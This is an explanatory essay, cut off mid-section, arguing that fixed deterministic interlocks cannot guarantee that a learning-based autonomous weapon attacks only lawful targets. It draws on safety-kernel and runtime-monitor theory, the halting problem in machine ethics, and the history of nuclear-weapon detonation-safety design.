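# The argument that no deterministic interlock can encode the condition of a lawful target

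## What is the argument, and what does a reader need to know to follow it?

Suppose an armed drone has two parts between its camera and its warhead. One is a neural network, a program trained on thousands of example images, which picks out possible targets. The other is a small electronic device with a fixed rule. It completes the firing circuit only if the drone is inside an area that an officer drew on a map, the clock shows a time within the mission, and an operator has armed the weapon. The drone cannot fire until the device completes the circuit, whatever targets the network picks out.

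Such a device is called an interlock. Interlocks are common in dangerous machinery, and designers of nuclear weapons rely on them to try to keep the chance of an accidental detonation to one in a billion. According to the argument, no interlock can similarly ensure that a weapon that picks its own targets attacks only what the law of armed conflict allows. The argument is easiest to see in a single case.

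The drone's network detects a soldier lying behind a wall, unconscious from a wound. He wears the enemy's uniform and has a rifle beside him, and the network correctly classifies him as an enemy soldier, as its designers trained it to do. The drone is inside the permitted area, the time is right and the operator has armed the weapon, so the interlock closes the circuit and the drone attacks. The law forbids attacks on people whom wounds have put out of the fight, yet no part of the drone malfunctioned and every condition in the interlock's rule was true.

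### Interlocks, determinism and learned components

An interlock blocks an action unless a stated condition holds. For example, a microwave oven cannot heat until a switch in its door latch closes. An interlock is deterministic if the same inputs always give the same result.

A deterministic device always gives the same output for the same input, but its rule may still be wrong. A trained neural network can also be deterministic if engineers freeze its settings and remove any random step. Engineers want the fixed device to be simple as well as deterministic. If it has a handful of inputs and a rule of a few lines, they can work through every case and show that the circuit closes in exactly the cases they intended, which nobody can do for a network that takes in a million pixels.

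A learned component is a part whose behaviour engineers fitted to data rather than wrote out as rules. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) contrasts weapons that depend on such components with an older, mostly rule-based generation. Its example of the older kind is the Israeli Harpy, a munition from the late 1980s that seeks out radar emissions and, according to the paper, behaves predictably because its tracking function is simple. Learned targeting tends to fail in less obvious ways. A model trained on vehicles in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert, and its operators may have no warning. The paper calls this brittleness, a rapid loss of performance outside the conditions of training, sometimes after changes that seem irrelevant to a person.

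That contrast explains why anyone would want a fixed device next to a learned one, but it does not show that fixed rules are enough. Even when a radar-seeking weapon follows its rule perfectly, the particular radar it attacks may not be a lawful target.

### Autonomous weapons

Under the 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The drone in the example meets this definition, which *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) calls the most commonly cited. The wording may change, because a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS.

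The definition is broad. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that it covers landmines, missile interceptors and missiles that home on radar, some of which have been in service for decades, and that a purely mechanical weapon can meet it. A weapon can therefore be autonomous without using AI. The argument about interlocks is mainly about autonomous weapons whose targeting depends on a learned component, since designers would most want to restrict those.

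The view that has prevailed in the United Nations talks is that the fence itself does not take a weapon out of the category of autonomous weapons. States have debated these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, and a group of government experts finished a report on them in September 2026. In a United Nations transcript from the closing session, the chair explained that the report's working characterization depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. He added that a weapon still falls within it if people fix a class of targets in advance and the system determines which objects in that class to attack. An officer who draws a box on a map and loads a target type has narrowed what the drone can do, but the drone still selects which objects to attack within those limits.

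### What it means to encode a condition

To encode a condition is to write a rule, using the signals available to the device, that is true when the condition holds and false otherwise. Those signals come from the weapon's sensors and data links. Human Rights Watch (2025), in *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban ‘Killer Robots’*, lists cameras, radar signatures and heat shapes among the inputs that such weapons use to identify a target. An interlock may also read a clock, a satellite receiver or a switch set by an operator.

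A little notation makes the definition exact. Write *w* for the state of the world, *s*(*w*) for the signals that reach the device in that state, and *C*(*w*) for the condition, with the value 1 if it holds and 0 if it does not. A rule *f* encodes *C* if

*f*(*s*(*w*)) = *C*(*w*)

for every state *w* in which the weapon might operate. No physical device meets this perfectly, because sensors fail and wires break, so in practice engineers settle for a rule whose error rate they can bound by analysis and test.

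A rule can fail to encode the condition for two reasons. The first is that the signals may not contain the necessary information. A soldier lying in ambush and a soldier lying unconscious may produce the same camera image, although the law allows an attack on the first and forbids an attack on the second. If two states of the world give the same signals but differ on the condition, no rule over those signals can encode it, whether an engineer wrote the rule or a training process produced it. A person who saw only the camera image could not tell the two soldiers apart either.

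In other cases the signals contain the information, but nobody can write down the rule that extracts it. For example, people recognise a gesture of surrender without being able to specify it in terms of pixels. A learned component can do better here than a hand-written rule, but its designers cannot check it case by case, as they would check an interlock.

The definition also separates two kinds of error. The rule may block an attack that the condition permits, or it may permit one that the condition forbids. Only the second kind matters for safety. A device that never closes the circuit avoids that error completely, but the weapon then never fires. A useful interlock must permit a fair share of the lawful attacks while stopping the unlawful ones.

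### The argument in four steps

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. An interlock guarantees only a condition that it can compute from what it senses.
2. The condition on which nuclear safety depends is of that kind.
3. The lawfulness of a target is not.
4. So interlocks leave a hazard uncovered: an unlawful attack by a weapon that is working correctly.

The first premise is nearly a truism. An interlock's output depends only on its inputs, so it can guarantee only facts about those inputs. Even the map box in the example guarantees only that the satellite receiver reported a position inside the area. To conclude that the drone was really there, one has to assume that the receiver was right.

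The second premise rests on how designers build the weapons. Safety switches called strong links hold back the firing energy until they receive a fixed pattern of events, the unique signal, and a switch can compute whether a pattern matches. The switch detects only the pattern, not whether a human being intends a detonation. Designers chose the pattern because an accident is very unlikely to produce it.

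Most of the dispute is about the third premise. Anews, in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), explains that under the law, identifying a target is only part of deciding to attack, because the parties to a conflict must also distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. The premise could mean that no sensors and no rule could ever settle such matters, as the title's "no deterministic interlock can" implies. It could also mean, more weakly, that nobody has such a rule for the sensors a weapon can carry today. The weaker claim is much easier to defend, and it is enough for a conclusion about weapons that engineers are designing now.

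The conclusion follows from the first and third premises alone. The nuclear premise shows that interlocks can give very strong assurance when the condition suits them, so the trouble with targeting cannot be blamed on a general weakness of interlocks. It also answers the objection that nuclear designers succeeded with interlocks and the makers of autonomous weapons need only copy them.

The conclusion is about what an interlock can guarantee. It does not establish how often a given weapon would attack unlawfully, which depends on the learned component, the place and the people who deploy the weapon. Interlocks can still reduce the danger. For example, a drone that cannot fire outside a set area on the map cannot kill anyone outside it, provided its positioning receiver is accurate.

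The phrase "working correctly" is important to the fourth step. When the Department of Defense first issued its directive in 2012, it said the aim was to reduce failures that could lead to unintended engagements. The causes of failure that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quoted from the directive at the time include human error, malfunctions, degraded communications, software coding errors and enemy cyber attacks. In most of these, a part, a program or a person fails, or an enemy interferes. The attack on the wounded soldier could happen without any of them. Road-vehicle engineers call this type of hazard a functional insufficiency, meaning that a function's specification or performance falls short although nothing has broken.

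### Why it matters where the limit lies

Confining a learned component behind a simple device is an established engineering pattern, which is the main reason to ask what it achieves. The best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists its three parts: a high-performance controller whose safety nobody can vouch for, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which of the two is in control. An interlock on a weapon is a simpler version, with a monitor and, in place of the safe controller, the option of not firing.

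The case for the pattern is that learned components are hard to vouch for in any other way. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, including Sha, write in *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) that machine learning inevitably has "long-tail faults", rare failures that make it unsuitable for safety-critical work without protection. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends enforcement during operation as a complement to testing and proof, particularly where a realistic system can't be completely verified. Aerospace engineers have also taken up the idea; *GURU* (2026) cites work on flight control and spacecraft.

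These monitors mostly check physical conditions. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the main concern of earlier work as the safety of the vehicle itself, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the drivable part of the road. A sensor can measure distances, speeds and boundaries, and a short rule can compare them with a limit. The pattern's success in those settings is good evidence for the first premise but no evidence against the third. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* also notes that engineers have to design a new switching rule for each use, so a weapon designer cannot reuse one from a car.

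An interlock that closed the circuit whenever the network output "enemy soldier" with a score above 0.95 would be checking the network's score, not whether the target was lawful. This would be true even though the device was simple and deterministic and engineers could verify every line of it. Bansal and colleagues note that designers normally forbid safety monitors to use machine-learning outputs. To relax that ban in their paper, they had to derive formal conditions under which the system stays safe. Anyone who wanted to relax it for targeting would need to derive similar conditions under which the system's targeting stays lawful.

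No treaty is about to settle the question for designers. The experts' report of September 2026 affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, but Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) records that the final text no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Anews reported that the convention's review conference agreed in November only to continue work for another two years. In the meantime, existing law binds whoever uses these weapons, and the people who design and review each one are responsible for saying what its safeguards guarantee.

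### The main objections

One reply is that an interlock need not encode lawfulness if it can encode a narrower condition that only lawful targets meet. The International Committee of the Red Cross points in that direction in a working paper of August 2026, which would bar autonomous weapons from targeting people and confine them to objects that are military by their nature (ICRC 2026). Others would leave the legal judgment to a person and have the interlock check only that the person has authorised the attack. That idea is close to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which Hepworth and colleagues note is the term the United Nations experts adopted. A more ambitious reply is that the third premise is false, because lawyers and programmers could write the law of targeting as rules for a machine to check. Some critics accept all four steps but doubt their importance, because human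 soldiers also attack people they should not, and nobody asks them for a guarantee.

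## What kinds of condition can an interlock enforce?

In the 1970s, computer scientists began to protect secrets on shared computers with security kernels. A security kernel is a small program through which all other programs must read and write the data. If the kernel is correct, nobody has to trust the other programs. Rushby (1989) asked in *Kernels for Safety?* whether a kernel could guarantee safety in the same way.

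He concluded that a kernel can rigorously rule out certain faults of commission, in which a system does something it should not do, but cannot rule out faults of omission, in which a system fails to do something it should. Other programs can act only through the operations that a kernel provides, so an action becomes impossible if the kernel has no operation for it or rejects the request. But a kernel cannot make another program request an operation or do its work well. On a weapon, for example, a kernel could ensure that the aiming program always runs before the firing program, but not that the aiming program picks the right target.

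Even this partial guarantee is attractive when the rest of the software may be unreliable. While working on an experimental neurosurgical device, Wika and Knight realised that a safety kernel would generally have to coexist with a large amount of potentially unreliable software. The kernel they describe in *A Safety Kernel Architecture* (1994) enforces its policies independently of that software, so engineers need to verify only the kernel. People who propose an interlock around a learned component hope to limit verification in the same way.

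Rushby also gave the guarantee a formal statement, which Ammann (1994), in *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control*, restates as

∀α ∈ op\*: P(α)

Here P is the safety condition, op is the set of all operations inside or outside the kernel, and op\* is the set of all sequences of those operations. The formula means that P holds after every possible sequence α. That includes any sequence a badly written program would produce or a malicious programmer would choose, so the guarantee does not depend on how the other software behaves.

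### A kernel for traffic lights

Ammann tested the idea on a real specification, the American industry standard for traffic-light controllers. Traffic lights are harder to program than they look, and in a study he cites, most versions of a traffic-light program contained hidden safety faults.

His safety condition P has four parts. The first requires that at least one of every pair of conflicting directions has a red light, except in the flashing mode that the lights enter at start-up or after an error. Under the next two, a light may leave red only after a clearance period on the conflicting directions, and may leave yellow only after a period of 3 to 25.5 seconds, which a traffic engineer chooses for each direction. The last part keeps the lights in the flashing mode for a minimum time after an error.

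The kernel offers seven operations, such as "turn this light green", and each one first checks whether it is allowed. To prove the rule about leaving red, Ammann had to examine only two of them, because no other operation can change a red light to another colour. Both check that the clearance period has passed. The rule therefore holds whatever the other software requests, in whatever order, even though a real controller's source code can exceed ten megabytes. He also considered a published example program with a known fault, which turned the north–south lights from green straight to red, a request the kernel would refuse.

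The kernel's guarantee covers only the colours that the software has commanded, because those are what its variables record. A short circuit can light two greens at once even if every command was correct, so real traffic lights also have a separate hardware unit that checks the signals themselves and can force the lights into a safe state. The hardware unit applies the same 2.6-second minimum to changes at every junction, whereas the kernel uses the figures for its own junction. If the traffic engineer has specified four seconds of yellow and two of red clearance, the hardware unit will accept a change after five seconds, but the kernel will reject it.

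The kernel enforces "never green both ways" on commands, and the hardware unit enforces it on lamps. Neither device detects cars, and neither can enforce "no collision," because a driver who runs a red light can cause one while both devices work perfectly.

Ammann requires that the variables in the safety condition be under the kernel's control. Taken literally, this rules out his own example, where the delays depend on the time, which the kernel reads from a clock and cannot set. It's more accurate to say that a kernel needs control over the action and a reliable reading of everything else in the condition. An interlock on a weapon controls the firing circuit but not whether the person in front of the weapon is wounded, so it needs a reliable reading of whether they are.

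### What a monitor can stop

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out the limits of all enforcers, including kernels, that monitor a running system step by step and halt it before a step that would break a policy. He notes that it makes no material difference if the enforcer substitutes an acceptable step instead of halting the system. His analysis therefore covers an interlock that keeps a weapon from firing while the rest of the drone flies on.

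A policy has to meet three conditions before such a monitor can enforce it. It must judge each run of the system by itself, without comparing it with other runs that might have happened. Once a run has broken the policy, nothing later can put it right. And every violation must show after a finite number of steps. Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties, a technical term from the computer scientist Leslie Lamport for the requirement that some "bad thing" never happens. If Γ is the set of permitted runs and σ is any run, Γ is a safety property when

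σ ∉ Γ ⇒ ∃*i* ∀τ: σ[..*i*]τ ∉ Γ

Here σ[..*i*] is the first *i* steps of the run, and τ is any continuation. In words, every forbidden run has a finite opening part that makes it forbidden however it continues.

One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The first message after the read would break the rule, so a monitor can halt the program just before it. No monitor of this type can enforce the rule that every customer who pays eventually receives the service. The seller may still deliver however long the customer has waited, so the monitor has no definite moment at which to step in. Requirements that something good eventually happen are called liveness properties, and they correspond to Rushby's faults of omission. Schneider notes that Rushby had reached the same division, but by an informal argument tied to the operations of a kernel.

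A monitor can enforce only safety properties, and it cannot enforce all of them. For example, it cannot enforce a rule that nobody may be denied a resource for more than a set number of seconds. This is a safety property because a violation occurs at a definite moment, but halting the program doesn't prevent the violation, since time keeps passing.

Schneider's monitors are also limited to rules that a program can evaluate for every input. He later made this requirement explicit with Kevin Hamlen and Greg Morrisett, stating that some program must be able to recognise each bad opening part after a finite amount of work.

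When a monitor cannot enforce a policy exactly, designers can have it enforce a stricter one. This also enforces the original policy, but it blocks some harmless runs. According to Schneider, this is how monitors deal with information leaks, which they cannot forbid exactly. Designers can also combine several monitors to enforce all their conditions at once, as the drone's interlock did with its map area, clock and arming switch.

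### "Never attack an unlawful target" is a safety property

The rule that a weapon must never attack an unlawful target meets Schneider's three conditions. Write a mission as a sequence of states of the world, *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, with *C*(*w*) = 1, as before, when the target is lawful. The weapon breaks the rule if it fires in some state *wᵢ* with *C*(*wᵢ*) = 0. The violation happens at a definite step, nothing that follows can undo it, and it can be identified from this mission alone. It is also a fault of commission, the kind that Rushby's kernels are good at preventing. An argument that interlocks cannot enforce the rule must therefore rest on something other than the rule's logical form.

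One such reason is that the device receives only signals. A device with a memory can use the whole record of signals up to the moment of firing, so its rule has the form

*f*(*s*(*w*₁), …, *s*(*wᵢ*))

Memory can help an interlock a good deal, since a record of the previous minute may show a soldier being hit. But two different histories can produce the same record, and no rule applied to that record can distinguish them.

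Timing is a further difficulty, because an interlock acts when the circuit closes and a missile may take half a minute to arrive. If a soldier surrenders in that half-minute, the interlock could have blocked the launch only by predicting the surrender, and Schneider's monitors by definition have no information about the future. A designer can shorten the interval by letting the weapon break off its attack in flight, but some interval always remains in which nothing can stop the attack.

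### The world and the machine

The software engineers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave separate three kinds of statement, which help describe the gap between controlling lamps and preventing collisions. A requirement (R) describes what people want to be true in the world. A specification (S) describes what the machine does at its boundary, where it receives signals and sends commands. Domain knowledge (K) describes how the world behaves whatever the machine does. The machine meets the requirement if S and K together imply R.

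For the traffic light, R is the requirement that cars from conflicting directions do not collide at the junction. S is the set of rules about colours and delays. K includes the facts that lamps follow commands, that drivers stop at red, and that a few seconds of yellow give them enough time to brake. The kernel guarantees only S. Cities accept this because they have good evidence for K from driving tests, traffic police and decades of accident records.

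The same analysis applies to devices with no software. Morgan (2019), in *Interesting new publication about safety for autonomous vehicles*, a post to a system safety mailing list, describes the London Underground's mechanical interlocking machines. Their notched bars fit together only in configurations that correspond to safe settings of signals and points. This makes it physically impossible to set the points for a collision, except between trains following one another on the same track. But at Barons Court and a few other stations, it is still technically possible to route a large train into a tunnel built for smaller ones, because the bars represent routes but not the size of trains.

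For a weapon, R is that it attacks only lawful targets, and S is that the circuit closes only when the signals satisfy a written rule. To connect them, K would have to be the claim that, on the battlefield, a target is lawful whenever the signals satisfy the rule. Even a simple, well-verified device cannot establish this claim, which has to rest on evidence about people, vehicles and buildings in war.

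### Three tests for an enforceable condition

These results suggest three tests for whether an interlock can enforce a condition.

1. Engineers can state the condition in advance, as a rule about signals.
2. The device can compute the rule from the signals it receives, before the last moment at which it can still block the action.
3. The signals track the fact that matters.

The requirement to state the condition in advance comes from the kernel proofs. Ammann could check his seven operations because P had been written down before he began. Writing down a rule is harder than it seems, even for software. Schneider points out that his rule about messages works only if the designer has found every way a program can send one, including ways "buried deep within the bowels" of the system. A legal phrase such as "has clearly expressed an intention to surrender" is written in advance, but it doesn't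 yet define the condition in terms of signals.

To pass the test of computation, a program must be able to evaluate the rule before the device has to act. Even a perfect analysis is useless if it takes an hour and the device has two seconds. The device must also receive the signals intact. Schneider requires that a monitor's input correspond to what is really happening, and that the monitored system be unable to tamper with the monitor. Jamming the satellite receiver can defeat a map box even if its rule is faultless.

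The tracking test covers the domain knowledge K, and it is a matter of degree. Engineers need a bound on the share of permitted attacks that are unlawful:

Pr(*C* = 0 | *f* = 1) ≤ ε

Here *f* = 1 means the rule permits the attack, and ε is the largest error they will accept. The probability depends on where people use the weapon as well as on the device. Suppose the rule permits attacks on anyone in enemy uniform with a rifle nearby, and one in a hundred such people in an area is too badly wounded to fight. After an artillery strike on their positions, the figure might be thirty in a hundred. The unlawful share of permitted attacks would rise thirtyfold, although nobody had changed the sensors, the network or the rule. An enemy can also change the probability deliberately, for example by leaving decoys or dressing as civilians.

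The table applies the tests to some conditions that have already come up, together with the signal on which nuclear safety depends.

| Condition | Stated as a rule about signals? | Computed in time? | Do the signals track what matters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting lights are never green together | Yes | Yes | Yes, if lamps follow commands and drivers obey them |
| The drone is inside the map area | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the satellite position is right |
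| A nuclear weapon's switch has received its unique signal | Yes | Yes | Yes, if an accident almost never produces the pattern |
| The network's score for "enemy soldier" is above 0.95 | Yes | Yes | Only if nearly everyone with such a score is a lawful target |
| The soldier is not out of the fight through wounds | No accepted rule | Unknown without a rule | Not from a single camera image |

The network's score is the condition most likely to mislead a designer, because it passes the first two tests. The only problem is in the last column, which a designer can't settle by examining the interlock.

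### Does the halting problem settle the matter?

A more radical argument would be that computers cannot decide moral or legal questions at all, however good their sensors are. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, come closest to proving this about weapons. They were responding to proposals to program robots with rules such as the Geneva Conventions to make them morally superior to human soldiers. They describe a situation in which one choice is clearly right, all the information is available and everything happens deterministically, yet no computer can always find the right choice.

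The situation is a variant of the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle about a runaway rail vehicle. An engineer with a bad record has written the software for an automatic railway switch and handed over the source code. A robot must decide whether to keep her in custody. It should keep her there if her software would ever direct a train onto a track where people are working, but must eventually release her if the software never would. The robot therefore has to determine whether any input can make a program execute a particular instruction.

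The proof that no robot can always do this rests on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops on a given input. No algorithm solves it for every program. If one did, a programmer could use it to write a program D that takes the text of any program, checks whether that program would stop when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it did not stop, which is a contradiction.

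Englert and colleagues connect the two problems by constructing a program A from any program B and input *y*. A accepts a string of *n* bits and simulates the first *n* steps of B on *y*. If B stops within those steps, A executes a marked instruction. Otherwise A ends without executing it. A always finishes in time roughly proportional to *n*, and some string makes it reach the marked instruction if and only if B eventually stops. A robot that could always tell whether the marked instruction runs on any string could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

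They also give a military version in which terrorists have altered the software of driverless convoys to make them crash, and army drones land on suspicious vehicles to inspect their programs. A drone must use deadly force if, and only if, the program is malicious.

The proof refutes the claim that a machine could identify the right choice in every conceivable case. It does not rule out an interlock that keeps a weapon from attacking unlawful targets. In the military version, a drone could run the convoy's program on one input after another and hold its fire until it finds an input that triggers the malicious instruction. If the convoy is innocent, the drone will search forever and never fire, which is the right outcome. If the convoy is malicious, the drone may find the proof too late to prevent the crash, and so fail to make a lawful attack. The robot's task in the railway story is harder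 because an innocent engineer must eventually be free. This is a liveness requirement, a type that Schneider's monitors could not enforce in any case.

A second difficulty is that the theorem concerns programs with unlimited memory and inputs of unlimited length. An interlock receives a fixed number of signals, each with a limited range of values, during a mission of limited length. The number of possible records of those signals is enormous but finite, and a table with "fire" or "do not fire" beside each record would be an algorithm. Any condition that can be determined from the signals is therefore computable in principle. Designers lack a way to fill in the table correctly, and they often lack signals that would show whether a target is lawful.

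Englert and colleagues call their situation "admittedly artificial" and accept that the cases a machine gets wrong may be rare, because the theorem is about the worst case. Whether a man is wounded or surrendering does not depend on what some program would do with infinitely many inputs. They recommend requiring manufacturers of intelligent machines to supply a specification and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets it. This is possible because the theorem rules out a single method for all programs, but not proofs about particular ones. They also worry that governments might misuse the result to excuse an unlawful killing as mathematically inevitable.

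Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, applies the halting problem to machines that learn their moral principles from data. He argues that such a machine cannot be a moral agent because nobody can guarantee that it will always reach a decision. An interlock does not need that guarantee, because its designer can add a timer that leaves the firing circuit open if no decision has arrived by the deadline.

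## How does nuclear surety reach one in a billion?

On January 24, 1961, the right wing of a B-52 bomber on airborne alert failed over Goldsboro, North Carolina. The bomber broke up and two hydrogen bombs fell out. One broke apart when it hit the ground, and the other came down under its parachute with little damage.

Neither bomb exploded, but the second came close. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* describes Parker Jones's 1969 memo about it. Both men were engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which is responsible for the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons. According to Jones, the bomb had four safety mechanisms, and the break-up and fall had damaged or activated three of them. The fourth was a low-voltage switch, set to "safe", that kept the firing signal from the explosives. Jones thought this switch was hardly foolproof, because bombers had sometimes flown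 with it in the armed position after a short circuit or a human error.

A safety mechanism can work as designed and still fail to prevent an accident. Weapons of that period carried acceleration or air-pressure sensors that were supposed to let the arming sequence proceed only when the weapon was on its way to a target. But a bomb that drops out of a disintegrating aircraft is also falling, so a working sensor can detect the fall and let the sequence proceed.

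### The end of the removable core

With the first nuclear weapons, crews kept the capsule of nuclear material apart from the rest of the bomb and inserted it shortly before use, often in flight. Plummer and Greenwood (1998), in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, call this the ultimate in detonation safety, because the weapon did not physically exist until somebody assembled it. Assembly became too slow as fear of a surprise attack grew, so from the late 1950s factories built weapons with the nuclear material already sealed inside. These weapons relied on switches instead of separation to prevent an accidental nuclear detonation.

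American nuclear weapons were involved in 32 accidents between 1950 and 1980. None produced a nuclear detonation, although accidents at Palomares in Spain (1966) and Thule in Greenland (1968) spread radioactive material over a wide area. This record is weak evidence that an accidental nuclear explosion was practically impossible, though military spokesmen took it as proof. If the true chance of a detonation had been 9% in each accident, 32 accidents without one would still happen about one time in twenty. The evidence is weaker still because some of the 32 accidents involved weapons without their nuclear capsules.

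Weaver reports that an early Defense Department study assumed the public would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major earthquakes. It therefore recommended a maximum probability of one in 100,000 per year for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 per year for atomic bombs. Weaver also cites another early study, which estimated a one in five chance of a hydrogen bomb going off in any decade if the weapons were loaded onto aircraft.

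### What the Walske criteria say

By the late 1960s, agencies were calculating the risk of an accidental detonation in different ways. Some calculated the probability of a detonation given an accident, while others also included the probability of the accident. It was often unclear whether a figure covered one weapon or all of them, or one year or a weapon's lifetime. Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon's Military Liaison Committee, settled these questions in a letter to the Atomic Energy Commission on March 14, 1968.

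The letter, which Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, quotes, limits the probability of a premature nuclear detonation "due to bomb (warhead) component malfunctions". It assumes that the weapon has received no input signals except specified ones, such as those for monitoring. Before the weapon receives the pre-arm signal, the probability must not exceed:

- "1 in 10⁹ per bomb (warhead) lifetime" in normal storage and operational environments;
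- "1 in 10⁶ per warhead exposure or accident" in abnormal environments.

Normal environments are the expected ones, in which the weapon must remain fully reliable. In abnormal environments, such as a crash or a fire, it must stay safe but no longer has to work. Walske added a separate rule that if the weapon's conventional explosive goes off at a single point, as it might in a crash, the chance of a nuclear detonation must be below one in a million. A nuclear detonation here means one that releases more energy than four pounds of TNT.

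The famous one in a billion therefore applies only to weapons that never have an accident. If *n* is the expected number of accidents in a weapon's life, the two limits together allow a lifetime risk of about

10⁻⁹ + *n* × 10⁻⁶

If one weapon in a thousand has a serious accident, the second term equals the first and the total is two in a billion. If 32 weapons that barely met the standard each had one accident, the chance of at least one detonation would be about one in 31,000.

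The criteria also exclude every detonation that follows the proper signals. The current wording appears in *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters. It no longer mentions component malfunctions, but its limits for normal and abnormal environments still apply only "prior to receipt of the enabling input signals". If a crew sends those signals and the weapon destroys a city, the detonation does not count against the one-in-a-billion limit, whatever the reason for the attack.

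### Following the energy through a fire

Walske's letter set limits but did not explain how to meet them. A new safety group at Sandia found that existing methods could not show whether a weapon met those limits. Earlier analysts had assumed, for example, that soldered joints would melt in a fire and break the circuit, or that a short circuit would disable the weapon. Plummer and Greenwood call some of these assumptions "grossly misleading". Analysts were relying on melted solder and charred insulation for safety, although nobody had designed them for that purpose. Weaver describes a "burned board room" that the group filled with scorched circuit boards, wires and switches to show visiting officials how unpredictably such parts behaved.

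The group's answer was an approach called Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, which is based on isolation, incompatibility, inoperability and independence. Wolfgang explains it with an accident in which a vehicle carrying a warhead brings down a power line and then catches fire.

The power line puts electricity on the outside of the warhead. Inside, a metal barrier surrounds the parts needed for a detonation and keeps the current away from them, which is called isolation. A perfect barrier would make the weapon perfectly safe but also useless, so the barrier needs a door.

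The strong link is a rugged mechanical switch that lets power through only when it receives the unique signal. Under a principle called incompatibility, designers chose a signal unlike anything that a crash, a lightning strike or a damaged cable is likely to produce. If any event in the sequence is wrong, the switch locks in the safe position, and in most designs no later input can free it. When the power line is the only path to guard, the strong links alone keep the weapon safe.

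The fire is harder to withstand because any metal weakens if it gets hot enough, including the barrier and the strong links. Designers deal with this through inoperability, which means making one necessary part fail early. This weak link is often the capacitor that stores the energy to fire the detonators, and they build it from materials that melt at a low temperature. In a fuel fire the capacitor melts and can never work again. If the strong links soften later and current gets through, the weapon has already lost a part it needs for a nuclear detonation.

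The design is safe in a fire if

*T*weak < *T*barrier

where *T*weak is the time at which the weak link fails for good and *T*barrier is the time at which the barrier or a strong link stops holding back energy. Wolfgang calls this the "thermal race" and compares it to asking whether an ice cream bar or a steel combination lock will melt first. Designers try to put the two parts side by side so that the same heat reaches both. Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, defines assured safety by the same order of events: isolation must last until the weapon has become irreversibly inoperable.

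None of this prevents the conventional explosive from burning or exploding and scattering plutonium. A weapon could do that and still meet the one-in-a-million limit.

### Why 24 events are not worth one in 16 million

The fourth principle, independence, concerns how the numbers combine. The unique signal is a sequence of 24 events, each of one of two types, which engineers label A and B. Spray and Cooper (1993), in *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons*, compare it to a maze in which a traveller must choose between two directions 24 times and a single wrong choice leads to a dead end. There are

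2²⁴ = 16,777,216

possible sequences, so an accident that produced As and Bs like a fair coin would hit the right one about once in 17 million tries. A designer might hope to claim this figure for the strong link, but Sandia does not.

Cooper (2002), in *Mathematical Aspects of Unique Signal Assessment*, gives two reasons. The first is that an accident might defeat the subsystem without producing the signal, because heat or impact can damage hardware. Let *I* stand for accidental production of the signal, and *E* and *M* for electrical and mechanical failures of isolation. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one of them happens is

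P = 1 − (1 − P(*I*))(1 − P(*E*))(1 − P(*M*))

The total probability is at least as large as the largest of the three probabilities. If the electrical and mechanical failures each had a probability of 4 in 10,000 (an invented figure), the total would be about 8 in 10,000 however long the signal was. Designers make the signal long so that it contributes almost nothing to the total, which then depends on the hardware.

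The second reason is that accidents do not behave like fair coins. The layout of a weapon's cables and circuits may make one type of event much more likely than the other, and nobody can find out all such biases in advance. Spray and Cooper illustrate the danger with a badly chosen signal of 23 As and one B. If *p* is the chance of an A at each step and the steps are independent, the chance of producing this signal is

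*p*²³(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 1/2 this is one in 17 million. But with *p* = 23/24 it is about one in 64.

The remedy is to use equal numbers of each type. The chance of producing a signal with 12 As and 12 Bs is

*p*¹²(1 − *p*)¹² = [*p*(1 − *p*)]¹² ≤ (1/4)¹² = 1/2²⁴

because *p*(1 − *p*) is never larger than 1/4. A fair coin is now the worst case, and any bias towards A or B makes the right signal less likely. The designers no longer have to assume that accidents are random.

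Each event in an accident may also influence the next. A signal that alternates between A and B has equal numbers of each, but a live wire swinging between two others might produce it every time. Designers therefore also balance the pairs, so that each letter is followed about equally often by A and by B. If each event depends only on the one before it, Spray and Cooper's formula gives a worst-case chance of about one in eight million that an accident produces such a signal.

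Cooper uses the same reasoning to explain why there are only two types of event. A signal with four events of four types and a signal with eight events of two types both allow 256 sequences. But if each event can depend on the one before, the worst-case chance of an accident producing the right sequence is one in four for the first signal and one in 216 for the second.

Balancing cannot protect against every pattern of dependence, and Spray and Cooper warn that real threats may be worse than their formula suggests. They allow for the signal being a hundred or a thousand times less effective than the simple count implies. Even if it were a thousand times less effective, the chance of producing it by accident would be about one in 17,000. They acknowledge that the choice of 24 rests partly on engineering judgment.

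### Multiplying one in a thousand

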